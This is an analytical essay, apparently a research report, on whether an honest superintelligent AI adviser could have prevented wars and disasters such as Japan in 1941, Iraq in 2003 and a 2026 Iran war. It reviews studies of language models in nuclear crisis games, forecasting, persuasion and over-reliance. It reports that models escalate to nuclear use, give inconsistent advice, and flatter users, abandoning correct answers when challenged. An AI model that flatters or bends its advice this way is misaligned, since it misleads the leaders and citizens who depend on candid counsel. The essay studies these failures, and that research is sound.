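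Trump could instead have attacked the missile sites and spared Khamenei, or given the negotiators more time. An honest adviser would have had to admit that delay would let Iran build more missiles, and that its leaders would seldom gather in the open again as they did that Saturday. It could also have questioned the belief Trump shared with Carlson, that he had to join because Israel would attack anyway. In December Netanyahu had asked for Trump's approval before striking Iran's missile sites, which suggests that a firm refusal might have stopped Israel. If Trump had persisted, the adviser could at least have told him to bring in the energy secretary and to ask America's allies beforehand whether they would help reopen the strait. Most of them refused when he eventually asked.

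Good advice could have helped Iran's leaders too. They met above ground that morning because they thought a daylight attack unlikely, and an adviser could have advised them to shelter in separate bunkers. Khamenei might not have gone, since he had told his circle that he would rather die a martyr than be remembered as a leader who hid.

### Was the war a mistake?

The answer depends partly on things nobody knows yet. The war removed a leader Trump regarded as uniquely dangerous and badly damaged Iran's armed forces. The blockade may still force Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme, and if Iran had been heading for a bomb, the war could look better in ten years than it does now. But it also killed people, caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record, depleted American weapons stocks and showed the Iranian government how much power the strait gives it. Gabbard's most serious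 warning, that Khamenei's successor would be more willing to seek nuclear weapons, has not yet been tested.

Critics and supporters also have to compare the war with what would have happened without it. Israel might have attacked alone, or the talks might have produced a deal or merely given Iran time. Whatever would have happened, Trump's forecast of a short war was wrong, and his agencies' forecast that Iran's government would survive has been right so far.

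### Which conditions held

The main dangers were knowable, because American officials had described them. Their warnings reached Trump, though less fully than they might have. He had cut the staff of the National Security Council, which is supposed to bring him such analysis, by more than half, from about 200. Former officials told CNN, in an investigation summarised by Ynet's Hebrew edition, that the council's staff were afraid to bring him bad news. The clearest failure was that Trump accepted Iran might close the strait but didn't believe it would hold out long enough for this to matter. A superintelligent adviser with a good record might have convinced him, but he had long distrusted the intelligence agencies and might have distrusted a machine that agreed with them.

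Preference is harder to judge. Trump wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb and to be the president who ended clerical rule there, and several of his advisers thought he had effectively decided weeks before the attack. Yet in mid-February he was still leaning towards a small strike, and he changed his mind after an argument. So a trusted adviser would have had a fair chance of persuading him to limit the attack or wait for the talks, and a smaller chance of keeping him out of war altogether. He controlled his own forces until the afternoon of 27 February, but he could not be sure of stopping Israel, and once Khamenei was dead Iran had as much say as he did over when the war ended.

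## How AI advisers behave and how people use their advice

De Waal's single memo is weak evidence of what present models would advise in a crisis, and it cannot show whether people would listen. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence on both points. The imagined adviser is assumed to give good advice, and the person it advises is assumed to at least take that advice seriously. The experiments give some support to both assumptions and several reasons to doubt them.

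### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The powers resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

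On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. At the nuclear levels, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice had been replaced knew that this was an accident.

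In 95% of the games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield, and in 76% a side threatened all-out nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents after GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

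GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. It held back so consistently in games without a deadline that it lost every one it played against another model. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Its opponents had sometimes predicted from its record that it would keep holding back, much as American analysts had predicted from Khrushchev's record that he would not risk putting missiles in Cuba.

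Some of Payne's scenarios pushed the models towards striking first, so a model that attacked in those games was following its briefing. One briefing said that the enemy might launch within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Another told the leader that defeat meant the end of the government and that "all options must be considered".

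That wording cannot explain the whole result, because nuclear weapons were also used in eight of the nine games without a deadline, where no briefing urged a first strike. The exception, GPT-5.2's game against itself, was the only game in the study without nuclear use. But the briefings in the games without a deadline did warn that backing down would bring defections or new challengers, and the scoring in every game also discouraged backing down. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent pressed on therefore lost territory. Khrushchev and Kennedy could each present a withdrawal as a success, but these rules made that very hard.

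Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through war games, suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that the texts models are trained on are another cause. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts learns the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not human leaders. That is a fair criticism of using the games to predict a real war, but it does not matter when the question is what a model would advise.

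### Models as advisers

Payne's models played leaders. Two studies from August 2026 asked models to advise one, and they got very different answers.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. About half were crises in which a real nuclear state had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

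The advice also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31% of the recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States, a gap that may partly reflect how those states really behave. The models could not propose talks or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to the same questions, so it is unknown whether experts would have been more consistent, but they cite an earlier war game about a US-China clash in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

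Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win. They did not mention civilians, and launching always led to victory. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, and its advice depended on language. When its side was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a launch in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

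GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare its behaviour under different instructions.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real nuclear state on a single decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
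| Touchent | Advise a state that can launch safely and is expected to win | 93 to 100% of runs |

The rows count different things. Touchent presented his test as a board game because some models refused to answer when he asked directly, so the models may have been advising a player rather than a government. Even so, the range of results is very wide. O'Hanlon feared a machine that would follow the doctrine of its day, but in these results the principal's description of the problem mattered at least as much as doctrine.

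A superintelligent adviser should not change its recommendation because somebody repeated the question or asked it in Japanese. It might still recommend a launch in Touchent's game, because launching was the correct answer to the question he set. Better reasoning would change that only if the adviser also considered things the leader had left out, such as the people who would die. An intent-aligned adviser would presumably ask about those people, since most leaders care about them to some degree.

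The effect of deadlines is more worrying for the decisions of 1941 and 2003. Nagano insisted that Japan's chance would not return, and Bush had an army waiting in the desert as the hot weather approached. A model that accepted such a deadline from its briefing might have urged them to go to war. A better adviser would first have checked whether the deadline was real.

### Forecasting political events

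Researchers commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score. For each question, they take the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares over many questions, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with consistently more accurate forecasts than others, scored 0.096. The general public scored about 0.121. Leading models scored 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they could not. A forecaster who always gave a 69% chance to what happened would score about 0.096, and one who always gave it 65% would score about 0.122.

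Those models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now very old. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that by 2025, newer models and models trained on questions from a prediction market had narrowed but not closed the gap with superforecasters. These results do not show whether the best models of December 2026 have caught up.

A good average can also hide failure on the rare events that matter most to a head of government. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o, another old model, on 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o predicted no escalation every time, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model caught all five without data identifying the country, but its published accuracy score implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms. At that rate, a leader might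 soon stop listening, as Kent warned in 1964.

Tests on past events are also weak because a model may already know the outcome. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know does not reliably work. They also cite a finding that models revise their forecasts too little in response to news. Intelligence agencies likewise revised their assessments too little when inspectors in Iraq found no weapons of mass destruction.

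A superintelligence would presumably forecast better than any of these systems, but nobody knows how much better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that social events can be predicted only up to some unknown limit.

### Changing a firmly held belief

Good forecasts help only if the leader believes them. Psychologists have often doubted that facts alone can change a committed believer's mind. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in 2024 by asking people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and then to discuss it with GPT-4. In two experiments, belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect). On average, people lost about a fifth of their confidence in the theory, and the change had not faded two months later.

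In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers tested what caused the effect, with 2,193 American adults. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time: they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI only to inform, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person. The effect persisted through all of these changes and shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

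Costello and colleagues measured belief only immediately after the exchange this time, so the new experiments do not show how long each version's effect lasts. Most versions in the first experiment had only about 130 participants each. The researchers planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed smaller differences.

This is encouraging for an honest adviser, which apparently doesn't need to exaggerate or manipulate to be persuasive. A memo that addresses the leader's own reasons might work as well as a long conversation. The researchers suspect that humans could persuade people equally well if they had the same evidence. Human advisers had good evidence in 1941 and 2003, but they seldom used it to address the leader's own reasons. The agencies' papers on Iraq after Saddam, for instance, were general and did not address Bush's grounds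 for optimism. However, the volunteers could give up their conspiracy theories more easily than a leader could give up a belief he had already gone to war over.

### Advisers that flatter

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models were sycophantic in 58% of cases. In about 15% of cases, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. A president might therefore get a more favorable forecast by arguing with the AI.

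Flattering AI models made people less willing to repair a relationship than candid models did, according to two studies with 1,604 participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Some participants read a model's answer to an imaginary dilemma, and others discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model for eight rounds. In similar experiments described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people also became more certain that they were right, trusted the flattering models more and rated them as less biased.

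People are also unlikely to notice the flattery, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Warning them does not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked with an AI about real conflicts. A label saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace.

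*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an ordinary model brought people's choices closer together, even though the model's language was flattering. It also made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and more confident. Making the model more flattering weakened the convergence but didn't reverse it. The researchers accept that flattery could do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

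These findings are compatible if flattery does less damage on questions of fact than on questions about one's own behaviour. A decision to go to war involves both. A model might correct a leader's estimate of enemy missiles and still assure him that he had been patient and that the other side was to blame. The imagined adviser is honest, so it would not flatter him. But a leader choosing between real products might well prefer one that flatters him and think it more objective, which is one of the dangers Goldhaber lists.

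### Following wrong answers

People can also trust an AI too much. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave participants access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Participants almost stopped admitting they did not know. Without a reward for accuracy, they were much more confident and much less accurate than people with no AI, and they gave up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. Paying for accuracy made them rely on the AI less, but the effect was still large.

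Explanations may make this worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that, on questions the AI got wrong in a tutoring task, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who did not. Written reasoning increased their reliance on the wrong answers. Evidently, facts and arguments can make an AI persuasive even when it is wrong.

People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. With one display, participants followed 67.8% of its correct advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. These rates mean they treated the advice correctly in about 62% and 67% of all trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed it. The second display made people follow the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

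A leader with a superintelligent adviser would face the same problem in an extreme form. If the adviser is nearly always right, overruling it on a hunch will usually be a mistake. But its few errors may come on questions where it lacks important information, as Washington did about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba. The leader would do better to ask what evidence a forecast depends on than to judge whether it sounds right.

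### Officers and governments

Few experiments use the kind of people who advise on war. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game for defence attachés, but the AI played the enemy. The most relevant survey comes from an Australian National University project that Erskine summarises in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust AI systems with different features. They generally trusted AI, and trusted it more when it was precise, used non-lethally, supervised by humans and governed by international rules. These officers may one day brief a president, but they were giving opinions about hypothetical systems, and the survey did not test whether they would follow a wrong answer.

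Australia's defence department funded the wider project, which ran from 2022 to 2025. Its scholars and practitioners studied what would happen if governments used AI when deciding whether to go to war. They expected four complications. AI could displace human judgement and make escalation harder to control. Officials could accept its output without question. Governments could struggle to justify a war to voters and other countries if nobody could explain how the AI had produced its recommendation. AI could also disrupt chains of command.

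Not all the participants were equally pessimistic. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes use the Cuban crisis and Able Archer as thought experiments to argue that AI could help leaders see that an opponent is acting out of fear, and that their own behaviour may have caused that fear. Reagan realised in November 1983 that the Soviets were afraid, and an AI adviser might have helped him see it sooner. Wheeler and Holmes still think that leaders have to build trust by dealing with each other directly.

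Toni Erskine, who led the project, worries that a machine's prediction could add false certainty and make a war look more justified than it is, and that leaders could feel less responsible for the result. She and Jenny Davis also argue that governments could slowly lose the ability to learn from mistakes. In their view, if a system is usually right, officials will allow less time to check it, and plans will follow patterns in old data.

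The project recommends that elected and military leaders stay explicitly responsible for any decision to use force and learn how these systems fail. It also recommends that governments assign staff to routinely challenge the systems' output. Most of this is based on argument rather than experiment, and it concerns systems that make statistical guesses and cannot explain them. An honest superintelligent adviser would state its uncertainty and give its reasons, which would address part of the worry about false certainty, but its honesty would not stop officials from spending less time on checks.

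### From volunteers to heads of government

Heads of government have far more at stake than the paid volunteers in these experiments, and higher stakes made the volunteers somewhat more willing to overrule the AI. Heads of government also have staff who can check an answer. But they have often committed themselves in public before the advice arrives, they choose who advises them, and subordinates may already be telling them what they want to hear. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so the percentages from these experiments should not be applied to heads of government.

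The studies mainly test whether people would believe an adviser. They provide much less evidence about the condition that failed in Tokyo, because most participants gave up nothing they valued by accepting a correct answer. The experiments on quarrels come closest, since people who agreed with the candid model had to admit a fault. But they only had to apologize, not give up office or accept defeat in a war.

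Some findings about present models apply to superintelligence better than others. Inconsistent answers and poor forecasts are failures of ability, so they should become less common as models improve. Better evidence should persuade people at least as well as the evidence present models offer. But flattery comes largely from how developers train a model and what users reward, and a more capable model with the same training could flatter more skilfully. Greater ability also wouldn't stop an adviser from pursuing a badly chosen aim. If a leader asks only how to win before a deadline, the quality of the advice depends on whether the adviser questions the deadline and the aim, and whether the leader lets it.

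## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the seven decisions. The columns on knowing, hearing and believing describe what happened with the human advisers. The columns on preference and control are judgements about what would have happened if the people in charge had known and believed the main facts.

| Decision | Could anyone know in time? | Did it reach the decider? | Did the decider believe it? | Would it have changed the preferred option? | Did the decider control the outcome? |
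|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's choice of war, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably not | Yes |
| Khrushchev's missiles, 1962 | Yes | Partly | No | Probably | Yes |
| Kennedy's response, 1962 | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Nuclear alarms, 1983 | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Chernobyl test, 1986 | Yes | No | Never tested | Yes for the shift, doubtful for the ministry | Yes, until about 00:30 |
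| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Partly | Barely | No | Uncertain | Yes |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Yes | Mostly | No | Uncertain | Partly |

In most of these cases, someone on the leader's own side already knew about the main danger or could have discovered it through an ordinary inquiry. The failure usually came later, when officials kept the information to themselves or the leader preferred a more comforting answer.

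Tokyo is the only case where preference clearly failed. The cases differ in how much the decider would have lost by holding back. The shift at Chernobyl would have lost a test, and Reagan lost almost nothing by reassuring Moscow, but Japan's army would have lost China. That loss also tends to grow as a leader commits himself. In the earlier threshold example, the leader accepted a risk of up to 36% when he would lose 30 by backing down. If he sends an army and this raises the loss to 60, he accepts up to 64%. A forecast that would stop him in July may therefore no longer be enough in November.

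Except in the cases of the reactor and the palm trees, the leaders' mistakes were mostly about other people's politics. They misjudged whether Americans would lose heart, whether Soviet leaders were frightened, how Iraqis would receive an army and how long Iran's government would hold out.

### What larger samples show

Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers University, has measured what different departments tell American presidents. He collected 382 documents from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, covering 61 occasions when a president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. The documents contain 5,404 statements by 176 people. Schub sorted 475 passages by hand and used them to train a program that classified advice as mainly about the opponent's military or its politics, including its unity and will to fight. He also counted words that express doubt.

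State Department officials were about 60% more likely than others to concentrate on politics, although this gap shrank when Schub compared departments within the same crisis. Words of doubt made up 5.6% of what State Department officials said, against 5.0% for everyone else. But they were hardly more peaceful than civilian defence officials, who took the more aggressive position in 30% of the crises, while diplomats did so in 25% and the two groups barely differed in the rest. A president who leaves out the diplomats therefore loses political knowledge and hears a little less doubt, but does not necessarily lose advisers who favour peace.

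According to Schub's book *Wars of ignorance* (2025), leaders consistently silence these advisers and become wrongly certain about how a war will go. His cases include the Bay of Pigs, Laos and Iraq (Rutgers, *Robert Schub publishes Wars of Ignorance*, 2025). Bush, who had sidelined the State Department, reportedly wondered in 2003 why people in Basra were not cheering. Schub counted advisers' words, which don't show what presidents believed, and six extra doubtful words in a thousand is a small difference. But the counts suggest that an adviser could help simply by raising the political questions that nobody in the room was asking.

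Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) covers many more countries. Jost calculates that states have failed to achieve their aims in more than half of the crises they have started since the Second World War. To explain this, he classified how leaders in 152 countries organised their diplomatic, defence and intelligence advice between 1946 and 2015. Under "integrated" institutions, the departments take part in the leader's deliberations and can check each other's information. Under "siloed" ones, they report to the leader but not to each other, and under "fragmented" ones, the leader decides largely without them. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed. Mastro (2025) reviews the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* and singles out the finding that these arrangements predict a state's performance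 in crises better than its regime type does.

Jost also compares decisions within the same country. Mao Zedong allowed wide discussion during a crisis over Taiwan in 1962, but by 1969, when his troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border, he had cut himself off from officials whose loyalty he doubted. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined his defence advisers before China defeated his army in 1962. Four decades later, India had a national security council and made fewer mistakes in a crisis with Pakistan. Khrushchev's government also fits the pattern, since for much of his rule neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main decision-making bodies.

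Mastro objects that Jost treats the officials' information as clear, when they often have incomplete evidence and disagree about what it means. Leaders may also misread accurate intelligence because it conflicts with what they already believe. Leaders also choose their own institutions, and those who want to hear bad news may both consult widely and start fewer foolish crises. If so, giving a better system to a leader who doesn't want to listen would achieve less than the statistics suggest. Comparing Mao at different times removes some differences between leaders but doesn't solve this problem, because he had become more suspicious by 1969.

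Trump's war with Iran was a partial test of Jost's theory. Mastro wrote in August 2025 that Trump seemed to be creating fragmented institutions, which in Jost's account make miscalculation more likely. Six months later, Trump went to war after badly misjudging how long it would last. But the main warnings had reached him, so the theory better explains who was absent from the discussions than why he disagreed with those present.

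Elizabeth Saunders, who doubted that a President Gore would have invaded Iraq, studies American presidents' decisions about force from the Cold War to Afghanistan in *The Insiders' Game* (2024). She argues that advisers, legislators and military leaders constrain presidents more than voters do. Presidents bargain with these people for support, and a president with a reputation as a dove may fight partly to keep the hawks on his side. If she is right, a president can know that a war is a bad idea and still start it because he needs the support of people who want it. To prevent such a war, an adviser would have to help him find a less harmful way to win them over.

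### The disasters that never happened

When an adviser talks a leader out of a disastrous decision, there is no catastrophe to study. Historians of catastrophe therefore mostly see the advice that failed, and this selection bias can make advice look much weaker than it is.

Suppose 100 leaders are each about to cause a disaster, and each receives an accurate warning. Seventy are mistaken about the danger, and the other 30 understand it and are determined to go ahead. The warnings stop 63 of the mistaken leaders and three of the determined ones. That prevents 66 of the 100 disasters, but historians will study the 34 that still happen. Determined leaders cause 27 of those, or 79%, though they are only 30% of the leaders warned. Anyone who looked only at the disasters would wrongly conclude that leaders ignore good advice.

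A leader who quietly dropped a dangerous idea after one conversation would not be on the list of cases. This selection bias matters most for Japan and Iran, where leaders heard accurate warnings and went to war. Their decisions are good evidence of how Tojo and Trump responded to warnings, but not of how often warnings work. The bias matters much less for Chernobyl, where nobody warned the crew. Including near-misses partly corrects it because they include successes, but people remember 1962 and 1983 because war seemed so close.

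Larger samples can include some of these quiet decisions. Schub's 61 occasions include crises that ended peacefully and chances to attack the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes in their early years, which no president took. His data cannot show whether advice was the reason. Collecting such refusals, along with the advice each president heard beforehand, would test the value of advisers better than another study of disasters. Jost's figure for failed crises covers only crises that states started, so it leaves out any that good advice prevented.

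Some of the missing cases count against advisers. They involve leaders who acted on a warning but would have succeeded if they had ignored it, and these lost opportunities are just as hard to find.

### Are motives really beyond advice?

Many motives that advice seems unable to change involve a prediction. A leader who fears losing office, for example, is predicting what his rivals or voters will do, and he may be wrong.

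The political scientist Dominic Tierney (2024) argues that leaders who believe war is inevitable may stop looking for ways to avoid it, and that if they also think they have a temporary military advantage, they may start the war they expected. An adviser could make attacking now much less attractive to such a leader by telling him that war was, say, only 40% likely if he waited. That would have been worth trying with Nagano, who told his colleagues in 1941 that the time to fight was now.

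But leaders may have reasons to cling to a false belief. Tierney also argues in *The Iron Dice* that fatalism can help leaders avoid responsibility for costly outcomes and protect their self-image. A leader who believes war is fated does not have to see it as his own choice. The adviser would then be challenging a belief that comforts him, and accurate odds might not be enough to change his mind.

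Leaders' fear of voters is sometimes justified. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) reports a survey experiment on how compromise, war and a foreign leader's rhetoric affect approval of an American president. In some conflicts, people judged a settlement by whether it looked fair, and they preferred an even division of the disputed goods. If the offer fell below that, a president seeking approval did better to take risks. Aggressive language from the foreign leader made war more popular and compromise less popular. An honest adviser might therefore have to confirm that a particular retreat would hurt the president.

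The same findings suggest that the adviser could also look for terms that voters would regard as fair, even if they were worth no more to the country than the terms already on offer. It could also propose asking the other government to moderate its speeches. Kennedy's trade of missiles in Turkey for missiles in Cuba seemed fair to him, but he thought he could make it only in secret. The findings are based on opinions about imaginary crises, so they show the direction of the pressure on a president better than its strength.

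A new option helps most when the dangerous act is only one of several ways to get what the leader wants. A treaty and a garrison might have satisfied Khrushchev if he mainly wanted to protect Cuba, and longer inspections might have satisfied Bush if he mainly wanted safety from terrorism. An adviser would need to find out which of a leader's aims mattered most, and the leader himself might not know until he saw an alternative that met only one of them.

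### Who chooses the adviser

Leaders also decide whom to ask and what to ask them. According to *The Role of Advisors*, by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, advisers gain influence by giving advice, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure, but leaders design the process partly to limit that influence. Jost found that nearly two in five leaders since 1946 had changed their national security institutions enough to move them from one type in his classification to another. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, he discusses how Mao, Deng Xiaoping and Lyndon Johnson gradually isolated themselves from the people who gathered their information.

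Jost's explanation is that good advisers are politically dangerous. Well-informed officials can oppose a leader in public debate or help remove him, so a leader who distrusts them may accept worse information in return for safety. An AI adviser could ease that problem because it has no party or army behind it and, if it is loyal, does not leak. A leader afraid to ask his generals a frank question might ask an AI in private.

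That privacy could also remove a restraint. Saunders's account implies that a president listens to generals and senators partly because they can make trouble for him. A leader who replaced them with a loyal machine would be better informed but would have fewer people to persuade before going to war. He could also fail to ask the machine the right question. Bush never asked his advisers whether to invade Iraq, and a machine that answered only his questions would have helped him plan the invasion without addressing whether to invade. An adviser that raised questions the leader hadn't asked would be more useful, as long as he didn't switch that feature off.

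### When better advice makes the plan work

An intent-aligned adviser whose principal wants to go ahead will try to make the plan safer, which can lead to more disasters. Suppose ten leaders, like the one in the threshold example, would lose 30 by backing down and so act if the risk of disaster is below 36%. Five have plans with a 30% risk and go ahead, while the other five have plans with a 45% risk and hold back, so there are 1.5 disasters on average.

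If all ten leaders then get an adviser that reduces the risk of every plan by a third, the risks fall to 20% and 30%, and all ten act. The average rises to 2.5 disasters, two-thirds more than before, even though every plan is safer and every leader knows the true odds. The result depends on how many leaders the original risk deterred. If all ten would have acted without the adviser, it would have reduced the average from 3.75 disasters to 2.5.

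*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes a case in which good information helped make a war possible. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japanese intelligence gave the army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region, and the army used it to plan an effective offensive. The chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. With worse intelligence, the army would have had a worse plan, and the government might have settled for less. Japan won, so its leaders had no reason to regret the advice, but the war was a disaster for Russia.

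In several of the seven cases, a loyal adviser might have done similar work by finding Khrushchev better hiding places for his missiles or Bush more troops for the occupation of Iraq. A developer could build an adviser that refuses to help with plans it thinks would be catastrophic. But that adviser would no longer be purely intent-aligned, and leaders might choose a rival product that did what they asked.

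### Advisers on both sides

Goldhaber hopes that rival governments with trustworthy advisers would avoid blundering into conflict, and Fearon offers a way to judge how far this hope is justified. Fearon asks why two rational governments would ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would be better off agreeing to the outcome of the war without fighting it.

Suppose two countries dispute a province that is worth 1 in total and can be divided. If they fight, the first has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war does 0.1 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the first country and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the second, so any division that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If the first side wins with probability p and the two sides suffer damage a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. It exists whenever war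 does damage, however strong or weak either side is.

The argument assumes that the countries can divide the prize or compensate each other for it, and that their leaders don't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed result of the same average value. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, though Hitler may have. But the prospect-theory account of Japan's army in 1941 suggests he may underestimate how many leaders prefer to gamble when every safe choice looks like a loss.

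Governments can still fail to settle within the range because they disagree about who would win. If the first country thinks it has an 80% chance, it will demand at least 0.7. If the second thinks the first has only a 50% chance, it will concede at most 0.6, so they fight. If advisers gave both governments the same 60% estimate, both would accept any settlement from 0.5 to 0.7. With these costs, the range disappears only if the first country's estimate of its chances is more than 20 percentage points higher than the second's.

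A country may also misjudge how much its opponent is willing to suffer. Suppose both agree on the 60%, but the first country doesn't know whether the harm of war to its rival would be 0.1 or 0.3. A rival facing the smaller harm will concede up to 0.7, and one facing the larger harm up to 0.9. If the first country thinks there is a 30% chance that the harm is 0.1, demanding 0.7 gets it 0.7 for certain. Demanding 0.9 gets it 0.9 seven times in ten and a war worth 0.5 the other three times. That averages 0.78, so it does better on average by taking a 30% risk of war. An honest adviser with no further information would have to tell the country this, although the adviser could add that the risk was avoidable.

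Asking a rival whether it will fight is unreliable because every rival has a reason to exaggerate its resolve. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Governments can make threats more believable by mobilising troops or staking their reputations, but these steps make war more likely.

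Trusted advisers on both sides could solve much of this problem. If each government knew that the other's adviser could not lie, a country that meant its threat could let its adviser speak, and the threat would be believable without troops. If a country kept its adviser silent, the other would suspect it of bluffing. The advisers could also correct the message when officials tell a foreign government something other than what their leader meant, a problem that Jost (2025) calls "transmission noise" in *Lost in Transmission*.

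Some secrets would remain. In 1904 Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength by explaining its plan of attack, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. But Russia could have learned a good deal without Japan's help. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea than the Russians of how good Japan's forces were, and an adviser in St Petersburg could have tried to find out what they knew. Many disagreements about strength may similarly come from a failure to use available information. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a government took an opponent's refusal to back down as evidence that the opponent was stronger than it had thought. A rational government should often draw that conclusion, and an adviser could point this out even if only one side had one.

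Shared knowledge does not help when the two sides cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the dispute lasts eleven equal periods and the prize is worth 1 in each. The first country has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but everyone knows that this will fall to 30% after the first period and stay there. A war still subtracts 0.1 once from each side's total, and the winner keeps the whole prize for all remaining periods. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.1 = 6.5 to the first country.

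The rival can offer the first country the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. From the second period, the rival could fight with a 70% chance of winning the remaining ten, so fighting would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9 to it. Once strong, it will not accept less, so it can credibly leave the first country at most 3.1. The best peace is therefore worth 4.1 to the first country, which attacks instead. Dividing the prize 60 to 40 in every period would give the first country 6.6 and its rival 4.4, which is better for both than fighting now. But both governments know that the rival would break that agreement as soon as it became stronger.

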